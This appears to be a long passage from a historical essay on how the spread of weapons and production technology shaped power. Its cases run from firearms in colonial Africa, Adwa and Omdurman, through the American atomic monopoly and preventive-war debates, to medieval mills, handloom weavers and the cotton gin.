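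Guns did not lead to a truce everywhere. The economists Samuel Lee, Ilari Passivirta and Alexander Zentefis offer an explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026). In their model, deadlier weapons deter attacks but also make people likelier to die before they can enjoy what they have built. Deterrence is the stronger effect where farming or trade pays well, and people there invest in peaceful work. Where it pays badly, they stop planning for the future and fight more. The paper applies this to West Africa in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where imported firearms brought escalating violence. New Zealand in the 1830s seems to fit the more peaceful case, since tribes with flax and potatoes to sell turned from war to economic rivalry. But Lee, Passivirta and Zentefis chose their historical episodes to illustrate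 the theory, so the episodes support it less strongly than a test would.

### The Brussels Act

By the late nineteenth century, European armies had replaced muskets with breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could load lying down and fire several times as fast. European governments wanted to keep Africans from getting these rifles. In July 1890, at a conference in Brussels against the slave trade, 17 governments signed a General Act that restricted imports of firearms and ammunition to most of Africa between 20° north and 22° south. Traders had to deposit weapons in official warehouses, and local rulers could not ordinarily buy rifles. The ban did not cover smooth-bore flintlocks or common gunpowder.

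The signatories had a humanitarian reason for the ban, since slave raiders did use guns. But the same governments were then conquering the region, and the ban did not apply to their own troops. The exception for flintlocks made the ban a poor measure against slave raiding, because a raider could terrorise a village with a flintlock, but a rather good way to preserve a military lead without ruining a profitable business. Bentley reports that Birmingham and Belgian makers were still sending 170,000 trade guns to Africa in 1890.

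The Act took effect in 1892, and governments enforced it where it suited them. It worked best where one power controlled the coast and wanted to disarm the people inland. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, had bought modern rifles through the British port of Freetown until officials there closed the trade. His blacksmiths copied breech-loaders by hand but could not make enough guns or good enough cartridges to stop the French, who captured him in 1898. The Act worked badly where European powers were rivals. France wanted to limit Italian and British influence in north-east Africa, and French traders kept shipping rifles to Ethiopia through the Red Sea coast.

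### Adwa, 1896

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles from almost anyone who would sell them. French dealers were important suppliers, and Italy had given him thousands of rifles in the 1880s, when it hoped to use him against the previous emperor. He paid for his purchases with taxes and the proceeds of trade in coffee, ivory and gold. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy that made Ethiopia a protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic one. He later renounced the treaty, and Italy invaded from its colony of Eritrea.

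On 1 March 1896, General Oreste Baratieri advanced on the Ethiopian camp near Adwa with about 17,700 men, several thousand of them Eritreans, and 56 guns. Menelik had roughly 100,000 men. Most had firearms, many of them breech-loaders, and he had about 40 artillery pieces, some modern quick-firing guns. The Italian brigades marched by night with poor maps, lost contact with each other, and had to fight separately. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and some 3,000 were captured, together about half of Baratieri's army. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead range from about 4,000 to 7,000. In October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept Eritrea.

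Rifles were only part of the reason Menelik won. He also outnumbered the Italians by more than five to one, kept the loyalty of regional lords whom they had hoped to turn against him, and benefited from Italian blunders. But an army of the same size armed with spears would have had to cross open ground under rifle fire, and Baratieri might have got away with his mistakes.

His purchases gave less protection in the long run, because Ethiopia could not make modern weapons itself. Italy attacked again in 1935 with hundreds of aircraft and with mustard gas, neither of which Ethiopia could match. Britain and the United States suspended arms sales to both countries for a time, which hurt only Ethiopia, because Italy had its own arms industry. Italy occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

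Before and after Adwa, Menelik's armies also used their rifles to conquer the Oromo, Wolaita, Kaffa and other peoples to the south, who had far fewer guns. His soldiers settled among them and lived on their labour. The spread of firearms to Ethiopia saved it from Italian conquest, but also helped it to enlarge its own empire. George Orwell's rule that cheap, simple weapons favour the weak has to allow for cases like this, in which the weak use such weapons to conquer even weaker neighbours.

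### Omdurman, 1898

Within two weeks of Adwa, Britain ordered an advance into northern Sudan, partly to take pressure off the Italians. The Mahdists had ruled Sudan since the 1880s, when their Islamic movement, led by Muhammad Ahmad, known as the Mahdi, expelled the country's Egyptian rulers. They had captured thousands of rifles and some modern guns in the process but could not replace them, and their workshops in Omdurman, the capital, made poor cartridges. By 1898 their best weapons were at least thirteen years old.

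General Herbert Kitchener reached Omdurman with 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, according to *The River War* (1899) by Winston Churchill, who fought there. They had 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims, the first fully automatic machine gun, and gunboats on the Nile carried another 36 artillery pieces and 24 Maxims. The British infantry had magazine rifles. The Khalifa Abdullahi, the Mahdi's successor, had about 50,000 men, many with only spears and swords. On 2 September he sent them across an open plain in daylight. Artillery began killing them from well over a mile away, and almost none reached the British line. Around 10,000 Mahdists were killed and at least as many were wounded. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and about 400 wounded.

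The Khalifa could have attacked at night, when the Maxims would have been less effective, and some of Kitchener's officers feared that he would. Even so, a better plan might have increased Kitchener's losses without preventing his victory. Britain and Egypt then governed Sudan jointly, with Britain in charge, until 1956.

### Steamers, quinine and allies

Britain had already fought the Mahdists once, with better weapons than theirs, and failed. In 1884 it sent an expedition up the Nile to rescue General Charles Gordon, whom they had besieged in Khartoum. The troops took months to get past the rapids and across the desert, and their steamers arrived in January 1885, two days after the city had fallen. The comparison with Kitchener's later campaign is not exact, because London had wanted a rescue rather than a conquest. But before Kitchener marched on Omdurman, he spent much of 1897 building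 a railway of some 230 miles across the Nubian desert. It carried food, ammunition and gunboats in sections past the worst part of the river, which allowed him to bring his Maxims within range of the Mahdists.

Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans conquered so much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century because several inventions together made conquest cheap. He assigns these inventions to different stages. Steamers and quinine got Europeans into the interior. When a British expedition went up the Niger in 1841, fever killed about a third of its white members. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river, gave his crew quinine daily as a preventive, and lost nobody to disease. Breech-loaders and machine guns then won the battles. Steamship lines, railways and submarine cables held the conquests together. A letter from Britain to India took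 five to eight months in the 1830s, but by the 1870s a telegram could arrive within hours.

In the terms used earlier, most of Headrick's tools shortened conversion time, and they were harder to acquire than rifles. Menelik could buy a rifle from a French merchant, but no African ruler could buy a telegraph network that reached London or a navy to protect it. Headrick claims only that conquest tempts governments more when it costs little, not that the tools supplied the motive.

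Other historians think this leaves out the people who did much of the conquering. In *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, Ronald Robinson (1972) argued that Europeans could rule only with the help of local people who saw some advantage in cooperating, and that empires ended when they ran out of such partners. Two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and some of the Sudanese had fought for the Mahdists. Fewer than 500 men served in Sudan's British administration over nearly sixty years, and they could not have governed the whole country without Sudanese clerks, soldiers and chiefs.

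Robinson's argument explains how colonial rule lasted better than it explains how it began. People often join the side they expect to win, and after a battle like Omdurman they can see which side that is. Where an invader's weapons were no better than the defenders', as at Adwa, local lords had less reason to join the invader. But a victor also needs people to collect taxes and govern for him. Hongi Hika recruited nobody to do this, so his series of victories gave him little control over the people he defeated.

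### The three cases compared

Sudan is the only one of these cases in which the side that first had the new weapons set out to rule its opponents and succeeded before they could catch up. Kitchener needed two and a half years, and the Mahdists were not getting any closer to having Maxim guns. Hongi had about ten years before his opponents caught up, but he did not try to rule them. Italy had lost most of its lead in rifles before it invaded Ethiopia, partly because it had given rifles away.

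| | Musket Wars | Adwa | Omdurman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the technology first? | Ngāpuhi, from about 1807, and in useful numbers from about 1818 | European armies, which adopted breech-loaders in the 1860s and 1870s | Britain, which had Maxims and magazine rifles by about 1890 |
| How long did others take to get it? | About ten years from 1818 for most rival tribes | Some twenty years; Ethiopia had large numbers of breech-loaders before Italy invaded | The Mahdists never matched these weapons |
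| What did the holders use the lead for? | Revenge and captive labour; tribes that armed later also took land | Italy tried to impose a protectorate and failed; Ethiopia used its own rifles to conquer peoples to the south | Britain and Egypt destroyed the Mahdist state and took over Sudan |
| What remained of the advantage? | Ngāpuhi had no military lead by the early 1830s, but the land court upheld the boundaries of 1840 | Italy kept Eritrea; Ethiopia stayed independent until 1936 and kept its southern conquests | British control until 1956 |

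## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A country that wanted an atomic bomb had to build one, because nobody sold them the way French dealers had sold rifles to Menelik. The United States exploded the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years between, only the United States could destroy a city with a single aircraft, and it also produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. If a large lead in weapons were enough for domination, the United States should have achieved it in these years.

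### What American officials expected

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, expected a much longer lead. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects forecasts by Groves and his contemporaries. In September 1945 Groves said the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. By November he was telling the Senate it would need 15 to 20 if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard guessed six years, and his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five in 1946.

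Groves thought, correctly, that the physics was the easy part, but he doubted that the war-ruined Soviet Union could build the factories. The industrialists who had built the American ones agreed. According to War on the Rocks, one estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy a plant for separating uranium, and five just to develop the barrier inside it. In 1948 Groves wrote that even with the project's complete blueprints, the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade.

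Groves also believed that he had secured control of the world's uranium. An Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the known supply, most of it in the Belgian Congo. But uranium had few uses before the war, so nobody had looked hard for it, and it turned out to be fairly common. The Soviets made do with poor ore, some of it only 1 or 2% uranium.

The CIA's analysts relied on the same geology. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that by 1948 they were giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and that they repeated this in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. They had better evidence from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. The United States made three to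 five tons a year. The analysts concluded that this implied a large nuclear programme, but decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore for one and kept their estimate.

Spies also shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. Historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviets a year or two. Gordin puts more weight on Stalin's ability to deprive the civilian economy of resources, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip factories from Eastern Europe without facing unrest at home. Groves had assumed a government that could not force its people to overcome the obstacles he listed. Those obstacles did slow the Soviets down, but Stalin's existing control over his people helped him overcome them and end the American monopoly.

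### How many bombs there were

The Department of Energy (1993) eventually released the official size of the early stockpile. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures. The stockpile was growing fast, so both sets of figures could be right if the official count was made in summer and Gartner's in December. The figures for aircraft are approximate and draw on work by the historian David Alan Rosenberg.

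| Year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, Gartner | Bombers able to carry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | A few dozen, in one unit |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | About 30 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | About 30 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | About 30 in summer, about 60 by December |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | More than 100 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | More than 200 |

At short notice, the air force could have done even less than these numbers suggest. It stored the early bombs in pieces, and according to Rosenberg, each took 39 men more than two days to assemble. There were too few trained teams even for the bombs that existed. The B-29 also could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack would have needed bases in other countries.

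The air force had a rough idea of how many more bombs it needed. In September 1945 it asked Groves for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy. Military planners later estimated that they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, a witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

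If domination required 400 bombs, the American monopoly ended too soon, because the stockpile did not reach that size until about 1951, some two years after the Soviet test. However, the United States could have built the bombs faster. It let production lag after the war, when many scientists went home and the plutonium reactors ran into technical trouble. A government bent on conquest would have tried harder to keep the scientists and the reactors working.

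### The Baruch Plan

The American government first responded to its monopoly by offering to give it up, on conditions. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. A country that wanted to cheat would have to seize a plant or build a secret one, which would give the others warning. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. It added that the UN should punish violators and that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

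Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and destroy any they had within three months, and then negotiate controls. Each side asked the other to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open a closed country to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves had already told senators that inspectors must be able to "go everywhere", including private houses. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs and then trust Stalin not to build any.

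The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan lapsed because it could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is little reason to think any plan would have stopped him. Still, a more generous offer might have gone further, and the American tests of two bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech cannot have helped. The plan would also have left the Americans as the only people who had ever made a bomb, an advantage they could not give up even if they wanted to.

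### Calls for war, and Russell's part in them

Some people wanted to force the Soviets to accept control. In June 1946 Truman wrote himself a note about stocking up on bombs, in which he proposed to "drop one on Stalin" and eventually set up a free world. He may only have been letting off steam, but *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012), which quotes the note, also cites historians who have found that senior officials seriously considered a preventive war to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb.

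Bertrand Russell argued for something similar in public. In a magazine article in October 1945, he proposed that the United States and its allies form a confederation with control of the bomb, press the Soviet Union to join, and treat a lasting refusal as grounds for war. This surprised people who remembered that he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but it was less surprising given *Icarus*, in which he had placed his hopes in a single group that controlled the world. Russell also thought time was short. Papers Past's *Europe's Fate in New War* reports a 1947 lecture in Amsterdam in which he predicted that if war came after Russia had a store of bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western part of the Continent, the Americans would bomb it, and the Russians would bomb Britain.

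Scholars still disagree about how to describe Bertrand Russell's position. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, holds that Russell called for preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says that he advocated a form of it meant to force the Soviets into a world government. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, replies that he wanted to threaten war in order to prevent one. Much of what Russell wrote fits the conditional claim that the West ought to go to war unless the threat of war made the Soviets agree to international control. The scholars differ mostly over how much weight to give the condition and whether Russell expected the Soviets to yield.

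When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz thinks that Russell's later accounts of his own views were mistaken. Whether Russell advocated war or only the threat of it matters a good deal for judging his intentions. It matters less for judging his advice, because a government that makes such a threat must be ready to carry it out if the other side refuses. The United States was not ready to do so in 1947, when it had 13 bombs by the official count.

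### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a large part of the explanation. Another part is that the Red Army could have responded to an atomic attack by overrunning western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and it did not know where most Soviet nuclear plants were. If it had attacked, it might therefore have lost western Europe without stopping the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

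Stalin behaved as though he had little fear of an attack. In June 1948 he blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin did not shoot down the transport planes, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months. The monopoly may have helped keep him cautious, but it did not stop him from starting the crisis or loosen his hold on Eastern Europe.

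The political scientists George Quester and Scott Silverstone object that weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States chose to be weak. It rebuilt its forces and greatly enlarged its arsenal in about two years after the Korean War began in 1950, and it could have done so in 1946. Quester and Silverstone put more weight on moral restraint. An unprovoked attack would have killed millions of civilians, and American leaders doubted that the public would support it. Most Americans had approved of bombing Hiroshima, so the objection seems to have been more to starting a war than to killing civilians in one.

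Bas and Coe add another explanation, that American leaders thought they had plenty of time. They derive it from a model of how the spread of a weapon can cause war.

### How expected diffusion can cause a war

Two states, A and B, divide something valuable every year, such as influence over a continent. The whole is worth 1. A has the bomb and B is trying to get it. Either may start a war at any time, and the winner takes everything permanently. Let *p* be A's chance of winning while it alone has the bomb, and *q* its chance once both have it. A war's destruction causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B each year from then on. The chance that B gets the bomb in any year is *λ*, and *δ* is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now.

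A begins by working out what will happen once B is armed. B will then demand a larger share, and A will be able to keep at most *q* + *b*, because B would rather fight than accept less than it expects from a war. B would like to promise now that it will not demand more later, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. The most it can credibly offer is to let A have everything until the day B gets the bomb. A attacks if even this offer is worth less than a war, which is the case when

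p − a + [δ/(1 − δ)] · λ · (p − q − a − b) > 1.

The 1 on the right is what A can get this year by staying at peace, and *p* − *a* is what it can expect from war. War is always worse in the short run. The remaining term is what A saves over the years by preventing a shift in the balance of power, and it grows with *λ*, the chance that B will arm soon.

Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, so that receiving 1 every year for ever is worth 10 today. A has a 90% chance of winning a war now and a 50% chance once B is armed, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. Attacking now is then worth 0.8 a year to A, or 8 in total. After B arms, A can keep at most 0.6 a year, or 6 in total. If B has a 5% chance of getting the bomb each year, the best peace B can offer is worth about 8.8 to A, and A accepts. If the chance is 20%, the best peace is worth only about 7.4, so A attacks. The weapon and the balance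 of forces are the same in both cases, but A attacks once B's yearly chance of getting the bomb is above one in nine.

In the model, the cost of war could also explain why A does not attack. If war costs A 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, war is worth only 6 to A. Peace could still give A 6.4 even if B were certain to get the bomb within a year, so A would never attack.

In practice, *λ* usually rises as a programme makes progress. If *λ* is 3% this year, 6% next year and 15% every year after that, A does best to wait two years and then attack if B has not yet succeeded. B therefore has a reason to hide its progress, so that A keeps thinking it can wait. Bas and Coe suggest that this happened in the 1940s. American officials thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before 1951 and put off the expense of preparing for war, but the Soviets got the bomb sooner than they expected.

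This fits the forecasts well, but Bas and Coe acknowledge that it cannot rule out the other explanations, since a government that finds war too costly and one that thinks it can wait will both neglect their armies. Later events favour the explanations based on cost and conscience. At the end of 1950 the United States had 369 bombs and the Soviet Union had five, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, yet the United States still did not attack. In the model the balance shifts completely once B has the weapon, but five bombs were far from parity with 369. The model also assumes that the winner of a war gets everything, but the United States would still have had to govern the Soviet Union after destroying Moscow.

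The general point holds despite these objections. In the model, the prospect of diffusion gives the leader a reason to fight before its lead ends. People who hope that diffusion will protect the weak usually expect it to do so by shortening that lead. Bas and Coe think this drove the Musket Wars, because the tribes with guns knew that others would soon have them. That may be true of some tribes, but Hongi Hika's record of revenge and his failure to occupy land fit the explanation poorly.

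They find a better case in the Six-Day War of 1967, when neither Israel nor Egypt had a usable nuclear bomb but Israel was much closer to having one. This gave Egypt a reason to attack, and some historians argue that Israel struck first partly because it feared such an attack. Other historians dispute this.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Eighty years after the first explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could make them.

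In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by their financial cost, which is lower when civilian industry already makes much of what a state needs, and by how much armed forces must reorganise to use them. Aircraft carriers are very expensive and require extensive reorganisation, so few navies have operated them well. The bomb is extremely expensive to develop, but an air force can start using it without retraining everyone or abolishing old branches of the service. Horowitz therefore expects rich states to acquire it fairly easily and poor ones to look for alternatives, such as an alliance with a state that has it.

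Horowitz's variables explain the first few nuclear states better than the later ones. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor, by accepting hardship and getting help or designs from abroad. Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any, although they are rich. The variables are more useful for predicting which states can adopt a weapon than which will want to.

Many states that could have built bombs had American protection and feared losing it. The United States also pressed allies such as Taiwan and South Korea to stop their programmes. Most other governments promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accepted inspections. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested before 1967. Their disarmament obligation is just to negotiate towards it. The early holders thus kept a legal privilege long after the basic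 technology stopped being secret.

### Orwell's forecast

Orwell predicted this small group of nuclear powers in October 1945. He reported that people generally believed the Soviets would have the bomb within a few years, which was closer to the truth than Groves's estimates. He suggested that two or three super-states would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another, and would use it, or threaten to, only on people who could not retaliate. They would divide the world between them, and the peoples they ruled would lose all power to revolt.

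He was largely right about the super-states. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. American leaders did hint at using nuclear weapons against China, which had none, during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55.

Orwell was wrong about subject peoples. Britain gave up most of its empire in the two decades after its first test. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later. North Vietnam and its southern allies outlasted the United States, and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet Union. In these wars the weaker side fought largely with rifles and other fairly simple weapons, the kind that Orwell had said would give common people a chance. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the rival superpower or its allies often supplied them. The bomb was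 of little use against such opponents. A government could destroy a province with it, but could not use it to collect taxes there or find the rebels among the villagers, and nobody believed that a government would use it over an ordinary colonial revolt.

Eastern Europe fits his forecast better. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Western governments did not intervene, partly because they feared a nuclear war. The Soviet Union and its allied governments relied on tanks and secret police to keep these countries under control. When the Soviet Union stopped sending tanks in 1989, the communist governments there fell within months, although it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

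## Mills, factories and the cotton gin

Unlike nuclear weapons, a productive machine gives its owner a regular income, and often some control over the people who need it or work at it. The owner of a grain mill, for example, could take a share of every harvest. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue in *Power and Progress* that whether anyone besides the owner gains depends on who can choose which technologies people develop and who can bargain over the proceeds.

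They reject the common belief that higher output per worker must eventually raise wages. An employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more worker would add, not the average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add ten more. Their employer then installs machines that make 300 yards a day with three attendants, and a fourth would add one yard. Average output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but the employer has less reason to hire anyone.

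Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe two ways workers can still benefit from a new technology. Cheaper production in one trade may increase the demand for labour in another, or the technology may create new tasks for people. Even then, they think workers may get little if they cannot vote or bargain together.

### Medieval mills

Domesday Book, the survey of England made in 1086, lists about 6,000 watermills, and windmills appeared in the next century. A mill saved households hours of grinding by hand. But on many manors the lord owned the mill and required his tenants to use it, for a toll of often around a sixteenth of the grain. Tenants could have avoided the toll by grinding at home, so some lords banned hand mills. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated the townspeople's millstones, and the abbey paved a floor with them. The townspeople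 tore up the floor during the revolt of 1381.

At Bury St Edmunds in 1191, a dean named Herbert built a windmill and argued that nobody should be denied the use of the wind. Abbot Samson feared losing customers and ordered his men to pull it down, but Herbert dismantled it before they arrived. Many carpenters could have built such a mill, so Samson's advantage was legal rather than technical. His rights as lord let him capture the gains and kept ownership from spreading.

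Acemoglu and Johnson make a similar claim about medieval farming in general. They argue that nobles and the Church took the gains from better techniques and spent them on cathedrals, while peasants stayed close to starvation. However, England's population at least doubled between 1086 and 1300, which would have kept peasants poor even under generous lords. The Black Death of 1348–49 then killed perhaps half the population, and wages rose despite laws meant to hold them down. This suggests that the number of workers mattered more than the lords' power. But in much of eastern Europe, lords responded to a shortage of labour by tightening serfdom, as the historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976. Labour shortages therefore helped peasants only where lords were too weak to stop them from bargaining for better terms.

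### The handloom weavers

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. An earlier machine, the jenny, was small enough to use at home. Spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that the poor had the jennies, while the rich had the larger patented machines. Putting those machines in factories let owners decide who used them and on what terms.

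At first the new spinning machines made weavers better off. They still worked at home on handlooms, and cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for their work. Between 1780 and 1800 they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. They had little political power, since fewer than one man in ten could vote, and Parliament banned unions in 1799. Acemoglu and Johnson's own example shows that workers with little political power can do well for a time if employers need enough of them.

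Weavers' average weekly pay then fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed near 120. A parliamentary committee later calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their figures suggest that it was not the main cause at first. In 1820 Britain had only 14,150 power looms and about 240,000 handloom weavers, up from 184,000 in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers probably drove down pay before most weavers faced much competition from machines. By the mid-1820s, however, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 such looms. The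 power loom is a much better explanation for why pay never recovered than for why it first fell.

By 1820 factory work paid about a quarter more than handloom weaving, yet most weavers kept working at home. Some did so to keep their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson described weaving families who worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat, none of which was possible in a factory. But power-loom factories then employed only about 11,000 people, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The fact that most weavers stayed at home therefore doesn't show how much they valued independence.

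Factory workers had also lost several ordinary ways to resist an employer. Local factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's factories, and the authorities allowed this even though they prosecuted unions. Until 1875 a worker who broke a contract by quitting could go to prison. When some 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, cavalry charged the crowd and killed at least fifteen. The economist David Ricardo, who sat in Parliament, said that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

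### Did other workers' wages stagnate?

Historians agree that the weavers suffered, but disagree about British workers as a whole. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argues that real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of the English working class in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) quotes the figures behind the claim. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the historian Charles Feinstein's index of real wages rose by only 12%.

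Such indexes depend on what prices workers paid, and the records are patchy. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 40% from 1770 to 1833, compared with Feinstein's estimate of 21%. Clark's series starts rising in the 1810s, while Feinstein's and Allen's start rising in the middle or late 1820s. All three show steady growth from the later 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson use Allen's price index, but say that new data could change the results.

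Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, raises a more basic objection. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true because workers mostly buy things they don't make. Suppose a woman makes 20 yards of cloth a week and her pay is worth 10 yards. Later she makes 30 yards, and her pay is worth 15. Her employer still keeps half of what she makes, but if a yard of cloth now buys a third less bread, she can buy no more bread than before.

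The gains were also small. According to figures from Crafts cited by ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by only 16%. England's population roughly doubled between 1770 and 1830, and Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome in the circumstances.

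If Crafts is right, early industrial Britain is weak evidence that machine owners deprived workers as a whole of the gains. The evidence is stronger in the cotton trade, where average pay across factory workers and handloom weavers fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820, even though productivity was rising fast. Wage figures also leave out workers' loss of control over their working day, which matters more for domination than a modest difference in pay.

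### Why workers later gained more

Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by about 90% and real wages by more than 120%. Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons. First, railways and heavy industry created new jobs in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, and American methods based on standard parts made unskilled workers more productive. Second, workers gained the power to demand a share of the gains. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, and gave many working men in towns the vote in 1867.

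Allen argues instead that new machines first made capital scarce and profits high, and that owners reinvested much of those profits until there was enough capital for wages to keep pace with productivity. He therefore sees the surge in inequality as part of the growth process, while Acemoglu and Johnson argue that harsh factory conditions and labour-saving machines were choices.

Wages began to rise steadily about thirty years before many working men could vote, so investment and new industries probably started the improvement. But there is good evidence that the law had kept wages down. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that after Parliament decriminalized workers' breach of contract in 1875, wages rose more in the counties where employers had prosecuted most often.

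### The cotton gin

British spinning mills needed far more raw cotton than their traditional suppliers could send. The cotton that grew best inland in the American South had sticky seeds, and one person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, which pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, could clean about fifty pounds a day. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821.

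The gin replaced labour in cleaning cotton but greatly increased the demand for people to plant and pick it. In a free labour market, planters would have had to offer higher wages. Instead they bought enslaved people. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and owners and traders forced around a million people to move to the new cotton lands. Acemoglu and Johnson complain that several economic historians describe the cotton boom without mentioning this.

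Whitney and his partner planned to keep control of the cotton gin by running the machines themselves and taking two-fifths of the cotton as payment, but local mechanics could easily copy the gin, and planters bought the copies. Within a few years, almost every planter who wanted a gin had one. By the time Whitney won an important court case in 1807, his patent was about to expire. Enslaved people operated many of these gins but gained no power over their owners. The gin's spread among planters made slavery more profitable, and planters used the profits to buy more land and more people.

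Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to Whitney. Angela Lakwete, in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), shows that Southerners were already using other gins, and that many mechanics helped develop the new type. Demand from British mills would probably have led someone to build a similar machine within a few years.

Historians also disagree about why the amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day rose roughly fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Edward Baptist attributes the increase mainly to rising quotas that overseers enforced with whippings, while Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute it mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. On either account, the enslaved pickers got almost none of the gain.

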